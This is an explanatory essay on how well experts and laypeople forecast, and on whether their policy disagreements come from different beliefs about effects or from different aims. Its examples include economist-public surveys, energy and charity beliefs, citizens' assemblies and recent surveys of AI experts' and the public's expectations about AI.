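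The experts' estimates were more accurate than the laypeople's. They were also more accurate than those of the quarter of laypeople who did best on a test of numerical skill, so numerical skill alone doesn't explain the experts' advantage. But both groups substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would be. About three of each expert's four ranges should have contained the answer if the experts had judged their own uncertainty correctly, but on average only 1.8 did. The laypeople were far more overconfident, and only about one in eight of their ranges contained the answer.

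Epidemiologists had more to base their forecasts on than psychologists did. By April 2020, they had early estimates of how easily the virus spread and what share of infected people it killed, and methods for turning these estimates into a forecast. A layperson might not know whether the death rate was nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. Psychologists had no comparable way of predicting how a lockdown would affect prejudice or life satisfaction, so their training gave them less of an advantage over laypeople.

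### When expertise improved accuracy

Experts had the clearest advantage in accuracy when they had to estimate a size and had some idea of what size was normal. A behavioural scientist who has read dozens of trials knows that a text message doesn't get an extra 12% of people vaccinated. An economist knows that surveys usually find strong support for spending more on schools. Such knowledge corrects estimates that would otherwise be consistently too high or too low, which is why experts' advantage is larger and more consistent for estimating sizes than for ranking them.

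More senior or more specialised experts were seldom more accurate than other experts. In the key-pressing study, full professors were slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and doctoral students were about as accurate as either. Academics who had published research on the idea behind a particular offer were no better at predicting its result. In Germany, the few professors who worked on the economics of education made much the same predictions as their colleagues. The academics in the key-pressing study expected the 15 most cited among them to be more accurate than the rest, but those 15 were less accurate.

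The tournaments on social trends are an exception, since teams with a specialist in the subject did better than teams without one. So did teams that drew on several disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. A specialist in political polarisation may know how slowly it usually changes, and could check that belief against past data. Nobody had a comparable record of how people respond to 15 different offers in a key-pressing job. Specialised knowledge seems most useful when people can learn from the subject's history, as Bolger and Wright's account of good expert judgement would suggest.

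The kind of expertise also affects which mistakes people make. In 2024, James Chu, Jan Voelkel and colleagues compared how well academics, practitioners and members of the public had forecast the results of a large experiment. The experiment tested ways of reducing Americans' hostility to the other political party and their support for undemocratic practices and political violence. The practitioners worked directly on these problems, for example in organisations that try to bring the two sides together. Both kinds of expert were more accurate than the public, but the academics were better at spotting what would fail and the practitioners at spotting what would succeed. A funder who can accept a few failures but doesn't want to miss a good idea might therefore prefer the practitioners' advice, while one with money for a single project has more reason to listen to the academics' warnings.

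A short test of accuracy can be a better guide to who will forecast well than a person's job. One of the 15 offers in the key-pressing study paid 4 cents for every 100 points. Forecasters already knew that workers had averaged 2,029 points for 1 cent and 2,175 for 10 cents, so a sensible estimate was somewhere between the two. The actual score was 2,132. People who came close on this question also tended to do better on the other 14 offers, which they couldn't estimate just by choosing a number between two known scores.

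DellaVigna and Pope used this question, together with how long people took and how confident they were, to select the most promising fifth of the online workers. They tested the method on people whose results they had not used to develop it. Individually, the selected workers were nearly as accurate as the academics. Their average forecast was off by 73 points, compared with 95 for the academics' average. Selecting academics in the same way improved accuracy little, because they differed less from one another. Many of the non-experts were poor at judging levels, but some were very good at it, and one well-chosen question with a known answer helped a lot in identifying them.

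## Policy options: disagreement about effects or about aims

Knowing which group makes better forecasts can settle a policy dispute only if the dispute is about what the policy will do. Two people can agree on every consequence of a policy and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because they care about different things.

Analysts can score a policy option by multiplying each of its expected effects by a weight, which shows how much that kind of effect matters to the person choosing, and adding up the results. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope's riskiness formula is a weighted sum of this kind.

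Suppose a government has to choose between retraining workers who lose their jobs and guaranteeing a job to anyone who wants one. Everybody agrees that retraining scores 3 on growth and 1 on security, and that the job guarantee scores 1 on growth and 4 on security.

| Weights | Retraining | Job guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on growth, 0.2 on security | 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 |
| 0.4 on growth, 0.6 on security | 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8 |

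People with the first set of weights prefer retraining and people with the second prefer the guarantee, although they agree on the facts. Retraining is 2 points better on growth and 3 points worse on security. If growth has weight w and security has weight 1 − w, retraining leads by 2w − 3(1 − w), or 5w − 3, which is positive only when w is above 0.6. Someone who gives growth a weight of 0.65 will therefore vote with someone who gives it 0.95 and against someone who gives it 0.55, so votes don't measure how far apart people's aims are.

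### Swapping effects and weights

When two groups choose different policy options, a swap test can help to show why. Researchers work out what one group would choose if it used the other group's estimates of the options' effects but kept its own weights for the different aims. They then work out what it would choose with its own estimates and the other group's weights. The disagreement is about facts if only the first swap brings the groups' choices together, and about aims if only the second does.

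The table gives four invented cases. In each, economists expect the effects in the example above and use weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so they choose retraining. The public agrees with economists about the effects of retraining but chooses the job guarantee.

| Public's scores for the guarantee (growth, security) | Public's weights (growth, security) | Public's choice with economists' effects | Public's choice with economists' weights | Source of the disagreement |
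|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 0.4, 0.6 | Guarantee | Retraining | Aims |
| 4, 4 | 0.8, 0.2 | Retraining | Guarantee | Effects |
| 2, 4 | 0.65, 0.35 | Retraining | Retraining | Both, and removing either is enough |
| 4, 4 | 0.4, 0.6 | Guarantee | Guarantee | Both, and each is enough to cause it |

In the third case, an economist who says the public has its facts wrong and a politician who says the public has different values could each cite a calculation that supports their view.

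The test works only if the list of effects is complete. *The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis* (Robert and Zeckhauser, 2011) divides factual disagreements into scope (which part of the world to study), model (how it works) and estimates (the numbers), and disagreements about values into standing (whose welfare counts), criteria (which outcomes count) and weights. In the American debate over health insurance in 2009 and 2010, for example, a calculation based on cost and coverage alone would leave out the disagreements about whether the reform should take account of illegal immigrants and whether the size of the public sector mattered in itself.

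Researchers can check for missing criteria by testing whether the effects each group expects, and the weights it gives them, predict the option it chooses. If they don't, something else is influencing the choice. People may also misreport their reasons. Robert and Zeckhauser point out that it is hard to persuade people to change their values, so advocates often present a disagreement about values as one about models or data.

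### What economists and the public believe

In 1996 the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University asked economists and the public the same questions about the American economy. The sample consisted of 1,510 randomly chosen members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates who specialised in domestic policy (Caplan, 2001, *What Makes People Think like Economists?*). Interviewers read out possible reasons why the economy was not doing better, and participants rated each one as a major reason (2), a minor reason (1) or not a reason at all (0).

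| Possible reason | Public's average | Economists' average |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.48 |
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| The government regulates business too much | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.56 | 1.61 |

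Economists earn more than most people and have safer jobs, which might make them less worried about imports and immigration. Caplan tested this in a second article, *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* (2002), by adjusting for income, job security, education, sex, race, age and politics. Economists' answers still differed significantly from other people's on 31 of the 37 questions. The adjustments reduced the gap on immigration from 1.01 to 0.70 and the gap on business profits from 1.09 to 0.93. Politics could not have explained much of the difference, because the economists' average position was close to the public's on a scale from very liberal to very conservative.

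Caplan also found that rich and poor people gave similar answers. For example, after similar adjustments, 44% of the poorest and 42% of the richest thought that tax breaks for business were a major problem. He concluded that people judge economic questions by what they think is good for the country, not for themselves. If economists do the same, they and the public share a broad aim but disagree about how to achieve it. This worries Caplan because public-spirited voters with mistaken beliefs might support a tariff that made nearly everyone poorer, while selfish voters with accurate beliefs would reject it.

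The survey is good evidence that the two groups have different beliefs about effects, but it can't show that those beliefs explain their policy disagreements, because it did not measure how much weight people gave to different aims. Two people who both want a prosperous country may still disagree about how many steelworkers' jobs they would give up for cheaper cars. Some of the survey's statements also invite a moral answer. A person who thinks profits are unfairly high may call them a major problem without having a view on their economic effects. The question about whether trade agreements had created or eliminated American jobs is more clearly about effects, and the gap there was still wide. On a scale from 0 (eliminated jobs) to 2 (created jobs), the public averaged 0.64 and the economists 1.46.

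The economists' answers are judgements, and they may understate some of these problems. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that competition from Chinese imports accounted for about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The losses were concentrated in particular places. The country as a whole could still have gained, but these losses make the public's concern about foreign competition seem less foolish.

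Caplan calls the public's mistakes biases. In *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?*, the economist Robin Hanson prefers to call them correlated errors if they come mainly from ignorance of economics. The difference matters in practice because errors caused by ignorance should shrink when people learn what economists know.

### Telling people the economists' view

In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) took 19 policy statements that a panel of 41 leading economists had already considered, simplified the wording, and put them to representative samples of about 1,000 American households. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. Comparing the economists only with people with similar politics and trust in markets reduced the gap to 30 points. The gap tended to be widest where the economists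 agreed most with one another.

For three of the statements, the researchers later told a new sample that nearly all economic experts agreed on the answer.

| Statement | Economists who agreed | Public who agreed | Public who agreed after hearing the experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel standards for cars | 93% | 23% | 26% |
| The NAFTA trade agreement made Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% | 51% |
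| It is hard to predict stock prices | 100% | 55% | 42% |

Telling people that economists agree is a much weaker test than the swap test, which assumes that people fully accept the other group's beliefs about the effects. People who hear that economists agree may not believe the conclusion or know what it is based on. Their responses therefore don't show that the public understands the effects and differs only in its aims.

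In follow-up questions about the carbon tax, 70% of the public said they expected fuel standards to make cars more expensive. The researchers then asked those who preferred standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset a petrol tax by cutting their other taxes. Only 17% said yes. Among the rest, 51% said they did not trust the government to return the money, and 14% said they did not trust experts.

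Suppose a petrol tax would cost a driver $300 a year, and fuel standards would cost her $150 a year by making cars more expensive. An economist who assumes the government will return the $300 thinks the tax costs her nothing. If the driver thinks the chance of a refund is 30%, she expects to lose $210 and prefers the standards. Both want the cheaper policy, so they disagree about effects, specifically what politicians will do with the money. An economist's training may give him little advantage in predicting that.

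Sapienza and Zingales found some support for this explanation in the rest of their data. Members of the public who trusted the government more were more likely to prefer the carbon tax, while economists' trust in government made no such difference to their answers.

Answers to the question about NAFTA may depend on whose gains and losses people count. Among people who said the agreement had made the average citizen worse off, 20% explained that they were worse off themselves. If a trade agreement gives 40 people $1,000 each and costs 60 people $200 each, an economist will calculate a net gain of $28,000. But if those 100 people answer from their own experience, 60% will say that the agreement did harm. This difference in whom people count can't explain the overall pattern, because questions about the average citizen produced some of the smallest gaps between expert and lay answers as well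 as some of the largest.

In some cases the two groups may have interpreted the same statement differently. Ninety-two percent of the economists agreed that the 2009 stimulus law had reduced unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. Among the public, 46% agreed with the first statement and 43% with the second. Sapienza and Zingales suggest that the economists took the first statement literally, so that one extra job would make it true, while the public responded to both according to whether they thought the law was worthwhile. If so, much of the 46-point gap on unemployment comes from different readings of the statement rather than disagreement about effects or aims.

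### Six policies for an economy with more AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing the data that the swap test needs, because it asked separately about the effects of policies and support for them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants predicted how much each of six policies would change annual economic growth and labour-force participation (the share of adults who are working or looking for work). They also said whether the United States should adopt each policy.

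The retraining policy would offer up to $25,000 a year to workers whose industries are at high risk of automation. The basic income would pay every adult citizen $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% sales tax. The job guarantee would offer work at $15 an hour or more. The table shows support for each policy and the median predictions for 2030, in percentage points.

| Policy | Economists who support it | AI specialists who support it | Public who support it | Economists' predictions (growth, participation) | Public's predictions (growth, participation) |
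|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% | 69.2% | 78.5% | +0.1, +0.5 | +0.1, +0.9 |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 64.0% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Large government programme to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 44.6% | +0.3, 0 | +0.3, 0 |
| Basic income | 37.4% | 34.6% | 47.9% | 0, −2 | 0, −1 |
| Tax on electricity used for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 55.2% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 34.6% | 57.1% | 0, +1 | +0.1, +2 |

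The economists and the public made very similar predictions but supported different policies. The rank correlation between the two groups' support for the policies is 0.43, and their support differed most for the job guarantee. The public was a little more optimistic about the guarantee, but the economists also expected it to bring more people into the labour force without reducing growth, so accepting their predictions would not give anyone a reason to oppose it. Changing the public's beliefs about growth and participation would therefore probably not remove the disagreement.

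Changing the weights on growth and participation would not remove it either, because the economists' predictions do not explain their choices. They expected the job guarantee to match unemployment insurance on growth and beat it on participation. If both outcomes are good, no weighting favours unemployment insurance, yet more than four times as many economists supported it. Similarly, more members of the public supported the electricity tax than the AI programme, although the typical prediction was that the programme would raise growth and the tax would have no effect.

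Both groups must have been considering something other than growth and participation. In written comments, one economist called the job guarantee "expensive make-work", and others thought it would draw people out of more productive jobs. Some economists supported unemployment insurance because it would help keep society stable, even if it did nothing for growth. AI specialists predicted a larger boost to growth from the AI programme than the economists did, but were less likely to support it, perhaps because they were concerned about the risks of faster progress.

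These other considerations could be factual or moral. An economist and a voter may disagree about how much useful work a job guarantee would produce, or they may agree on that but disagree about how much it matters to give everyone a job. They may even disagree about whether an effect is good. If a basic income lets a parent leave a dull job to look after a child, labour force participation falls, but some people would consider that a benefit. For a full swap test, researchers would have to ask participants about effects on poverty, public spending and the quality of jobs, and how much each outcome mattered to them.

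The medians also leave out individual differences, so economists who supported the job guarantee may have expected better results from it than their colleagues did. Only about a third of the economists were based in North America, so they were not typical of those who advise the American government. Even so, support for the job guarantee was 43 points lower among the economists than among the public, and the superforecasters (28.9% in favour) and AI specialists also supported it much less than the public did.

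### Disagreement among economists

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists' disagreements about policy usually come from different predictions, so better evidence should resolve them. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) tested this on 65 labour economists and 69 specialists in public finance at 40 leading American universities. The economists rated their support for policies in their own field from 0 to 100. They also estimated relevant quantities, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose, and answered questions about values, such as how far they favoured redistributing income.

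At least three-quarters of the economists took the same side on only one of 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax. The average rating for raising the minimum wage was 53, but a quarter of the labour economists gave it 37 or less and another quarter gave it 76 or more. The economists' support for a policy was usually more closely related to their values than to their estimates, contrary to what Friedman's view implies.

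Facts may have mattered more to the economists than the weak correlation between their estimates and their policy positions implies. Their estimates were widely scattered, and many gave ranges so narrow that they excluded the group's average. Rough guesses measure beliefs poorly, which weakens correlations. The questions about values were also more like the questions about policy, which could have made those answers match more closely. The finding is still a problem for a minister who asks economists what to do, because their recommendations will depend partly on how much they care about inequality.

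### Energy savings and charities

A gap between expert and lay judgements is easier to identify as factual when everyone has the same stated aim. In 2010 Shahzeen Attari and colleagues asked 505 Americans to name the most effective thing they could do to save energy. About 55% named ways of using things less, such as switching off lights, and only 12% named more efficient equipment, which experts generally recommend because it usually saves more. Participants also estimated how much energy various appliances and activities use or save. Their estimates were too low by a factor of 2.8 on average. They slightly overestimated the figures for low-energy items and greatly underestimated those for high-energy ones.

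The size of these errors depends partly on the method. The researchers had told participants how much energy a 100-watt bulb uses, as a guide, and Shane Frederick and colleagues objected in 2011 that a different guide would have produced different estimates, as it did in the early work on causes of death. But *Consumers' perceptions of energy use and energy savings* (Lesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) found the same general pattern across 14 studies of household electricity. People often overestimated the use of low-energy appliances, underestimated that of high-energy ones, and preferred cutting back to buying efficient equipment.

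Suppose a householder thinks switching off a lamp will save 40 units of electricity a year and replacing an old freezer will save 30, when the true figures are 18 and 300. If she wants to save as much electricity as possible, correcting her figures reverses her ranking of the two options without changing her aim. But it may not change what she does. A new freezer costs money, and a tenant may not be allowed to replace the landlord's boiler, so some people who know the right figures will sensibly go on switching off lights.

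Beliefs about charities contain an even larger error, if the experts are right. Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported in 2020 that laypeople thought the most effective charities for the world's poor did about 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the average one, while experts thought they did about 100 times as much. The experts' figure is an estimate, and comparing a charity that prevents malaria with one that builds schools requires a judgement about what counts as good. But differences in that judgement would have to be enormous to explain the gap between the two figures.

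A donor's aims and beliefs can interact. Suppose a donor feels a personal tie to an average charity and values the good it does twice as highly as the same amount of good done elsewhere. She should stay with it if the best charity is only 1.5 times as effective but switch if the best charity is 100 times as effective, even though her preference for her own charity is equally strong in both cases.

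Caviola and colleagues also carried out something close to a real swap of effects by telling people how much charities differ in effectiveness. People then gave more to the most effective charity and less to an average one. The information made more difference than it did in Sapienza and Zingales's study, perhaps because it described the effects themselves, whereas Sapienza and Zingales told people only what economists concluded. But in 2018 Jonathan Berman and colleagues found that even when they had information about effectiveness, many people would choose a less effective charity if they cared more about its cause. The factual error therefore explains part of the gap between donors and experts, and donors' attachment to particular causes explains some of the rest.

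### Citizens' assemblies and climate plans

In several European countries, assemblies of randomly selected citizens have recommended climate policies after hearing from experts, much as the informed electricity panels did. In 2023 Jonas Lage and colleagues compared recommendations from assemblies in ten countries and at EU level with EU governments' official energy and climate plans. They looked for "sufficiency" policies, which reduce demand for things like flights, car journeys and living space instead of making them cleaner. Of the assemblies' 860 recommendations for cutting emissions, 39% included such measures, a share three to six times as high as in the governments' plans. The assemblies also favoured regulation more than the governments did, and where they recorded votes, the sufficiency policies received 93% approval on average.

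This difference may be one of aims, with citizens caring more about the climate or less about economic growth than their governments do, or citizens may have expected these policies to cut emissions by more or cause less hardship. The comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities because it covers only what each side proposed. The researchers did not have the effects that citizens and officials expected from the same policies, or the weights each side gave those effects, so they could not swap one side's expectations or weights for the other's.

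Governments also face pressures that assemblies don't. In 2020 a French assembly of 150 citizens proposed lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour, and President Macron rejected the proposal. He might have thought that it would save little fuel, or that drivers' time was worth more than the fuel saved. Or he might have privately agreed with the citizens but feared a repeat of the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun in 2018 over a fuel tax. Only the first reason would be a disagreement about the policy's effect on emissions.

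Official plans also differ from expert rankings, because ministers, civil servants and lobbyists all help to shape them, and many climate specialists want stronger measures than their governments do. Counting proposals can mislead too, since one carbon tax may cut emissions more than 20 rules about advertising or short flights would combined. A more informative study would give assembly members, officials and independent specialists the same short list of policies. It would ask them to estimate the emissions saved, the cost to households and the loss of convenience, and then to say how much each of these matters.

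## Artificial intelligence: where experts and the public agree and differ

Researchers have recently asked specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) and the public many of the same questions about what AI will do, how worried they are and whether governments will regulate it enough. Most of the answers concern the next 20 years or more, so nobody yet knows which group is right. But a few of the forecasts can already be checked, some much sooner than either group expected.

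### Hopes and worries in the United States

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 American adults. The adults, from a nationally representative panel, answered in August 2024, and the experts answered between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work concerned AI.

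| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
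| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that the government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public, but just as worried about false information and bias. A third of the public did not say whether AI would benefit or harm them, but this uncertainty explains little of the gap in optimism. Among those who did say, 36% of the public expected to benefit, compared with 84% of the experts.

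The shortage of women in AI research does not explain the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public, so even female experts were more hopeful than men in the public. These percentages imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If the public sample had contained the same share of men, the proportion expecting a positive effect would have risen only from 17% to about 19%.

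Career and self-interest may matter more, since most of the experts expected to gain from AI themselves. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. But experts were at least as likely as the public to expect job losses in some occupations. Sixty-two percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, and about three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers.

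The agreement about regulation is real but limited. Two people could both say they worry about too little regulation and still oppose each other's proposals, if one wants the government to license every powerful AI system and the other only wants labels on AI-made pictures.

### Weighing risk against benefit

Experts could be more favourable to AI because they expect less harm from it, or because they give the same harm less weight. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found signs of both. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the German public about 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. They used the psychometric method, having each person rate 15 randomly chosen scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

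The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, than the public did when rating overall value. So, as with policies, the two groups could agree about every risk and benefit and still disagree about a scenario's overall value.

The evidence that the groups use different weights is uncertain, though. A person who already likes AI may rate it as valuable, beneficial and safe because of that feeling, without weighing anything, as in Slovic's affect heuristic. The expert averages for single scenarios are also rough, since 119 experts rating 15 scenarios each gives only about 25 ratings per scenario.

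Experts and the public gave similar evaluations of AI that makes medical diagnoses and of criminals' use of AI. They differed over AI that decides court cases or makes political decisions. Better information about accuracy might not resolve these differences, because a person can believe that an AI judge would make fewer mistakes and still object to being tried by it.

### Researchers around the world and the British public

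*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Each had written at least one paper in an AI-related category of a large online archive since 2020, a criterion that includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The survey reused questions from British surveys of 2023 to make the answers comparable.

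The researchers and the British public both picked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms from a list. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. The two groups differed widely on benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The risks outweighed the benefits in the view of 9% of the researchers and 28% of the public.

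The researchers worked in 92 countries, and only 11% were in Britain. If people elsewhere welcome AI more than the British do, nationality could produce a gap that looks like an effect of expertise, just as a larger share of men among experts can. O'Donovan and colleagues checked and found that researchers based in Britain did not differ much from the others. Timing could also affect the comparison, because the British public answered in 2023 and the researchers in mid-2024, and opinions about AI may have changed in between. The survey of researchers also had a low response rate, with 4,260 usable answers from 99,516 invitations.

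Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future, when asked in an open question what one thing worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, but the answers cannot establish that, because a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity may still worry most about the fake videos she sees every day.

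Many specialists have both high hopes for AI and serious fears about it. In a 2025 comparison that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, Bao and colleagues sorted 2,352 AI scientists and members of the public by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists saw AI as simply positive.

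### A panel that gives probabilities

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, asks its members every month to forecast probabilities and quantities for specific dates, so their answers are easier to check later than answers to surveys about hopes and worries. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so an economist who has never built an AI system can count as an expert. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

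In 2025 the experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. For example, the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made much the same forecasts. Where AI experts work seems to affect their trust in companies more than their expectations of the technology, though the evidence comes from two different surveys.

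The table combines two later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. The first four rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, whose participants answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The last row comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, whose participants answered between 19 May and 10 June.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
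| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Year when AI will manage 80% success on eight-hour software tasks (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Probability of a major harm event caused by AI by the end of 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

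The first question is close to Pew's, and experts gave similar answers in both surveys (57.5% here and 56% in Pew's). But the public's figure is 42% here, compared with 17% in Pew's survey, so the gap is about 16 points rather than 39. Some Americans may have become more positive about AI in the 20 months between the surveys. The samples also differ, because the panel's public members are largely people who were especially active in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the national population, but weighting by age or education doesn't correct for their greater interest in surveys about the future.

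Experts and the public gave nearly identical answers about AI and relationships, but in Pew's survey the public was much more concerned about losing human connection. The two groups may expect a similar effect but differ in how much it bothers them. In the same way, economists and the public made similar predictions about a job guarantee but disagreed about whether to adopt one.

The last row reverses the usual pattern. The public gave a major harm event (one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage) about half the probability that the experts did. The superforecasters, who were the most optimistic about AI's overall effect, gave the highest probability. It is consistent to expect both a good overall effect and a major harm event, just as most people who think cars have been good for their country also know that cars kill thousands of people a year.

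Different expectations about AI progress probably explain the reversal better than attitudes to danger do. Someone who expects AI to help run power grids and weapons within a few years will think that at least one such event in 24 years is likely. The public expected AI to improve much more slowly than the experts did. The experts' estimates also depended heavily on the speed of progress. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 if progress is slow until 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

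Estimates of the most extreme risks depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 50% before the talk and 70% after it. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. This gap is not a reliable measure of how laypeople and experts differ, because the audience had chosen to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and ten of the attendees called themselves experts.

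The choice of experts can have just as large an effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 people whom the organisers recruited because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

### An early proof

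In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the problems by the time of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecasts of 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public made similar forecasts.

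In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the problems, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

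A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. On the 2030 question the median expert's 20% scores 0.64, and because superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, the result hardly separates the three groups. It separates individual experts much more. A quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030, for a score of 0.25 or better, and another quarter gave 10% or less, for a score of 0.81 or worse.

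Some of the low forecasts may have been about the prize rather than AI. The Clay rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, so some forecasters thought the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. If a solution counts only once the prize is awarded, the fluid problem could not count before September 2028, and a low probability for 2027 could be right without reflecting any particular view of AI's mathematical ability.

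The forecasts made closer to the event are harder to excuse. Williams reports that after the first solution, superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. He also reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the public forecasting website Metaculus, 21 forecasters in November 2025 expected a solution around 2059 (*Next Millennium Prize Problem Solved by AI*). Just before the announcement, the site's forecast was still about 2035, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many of its forecasters do not keep their numbers up to date. A leading mathematician, skilled forecasters and interested members of the public all expected a solution years later than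 it came.

Experts on the panel had made the same kind of error about programming. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from November and December 2025, expected AI's best score on a set of hard coding problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had together solved three.

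The public's forecasts were only slightly worse for the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. In the spring of 2026, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, which was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two.

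### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of those questions were about AI's results on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

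| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | *24.6%* | *9.7%* |

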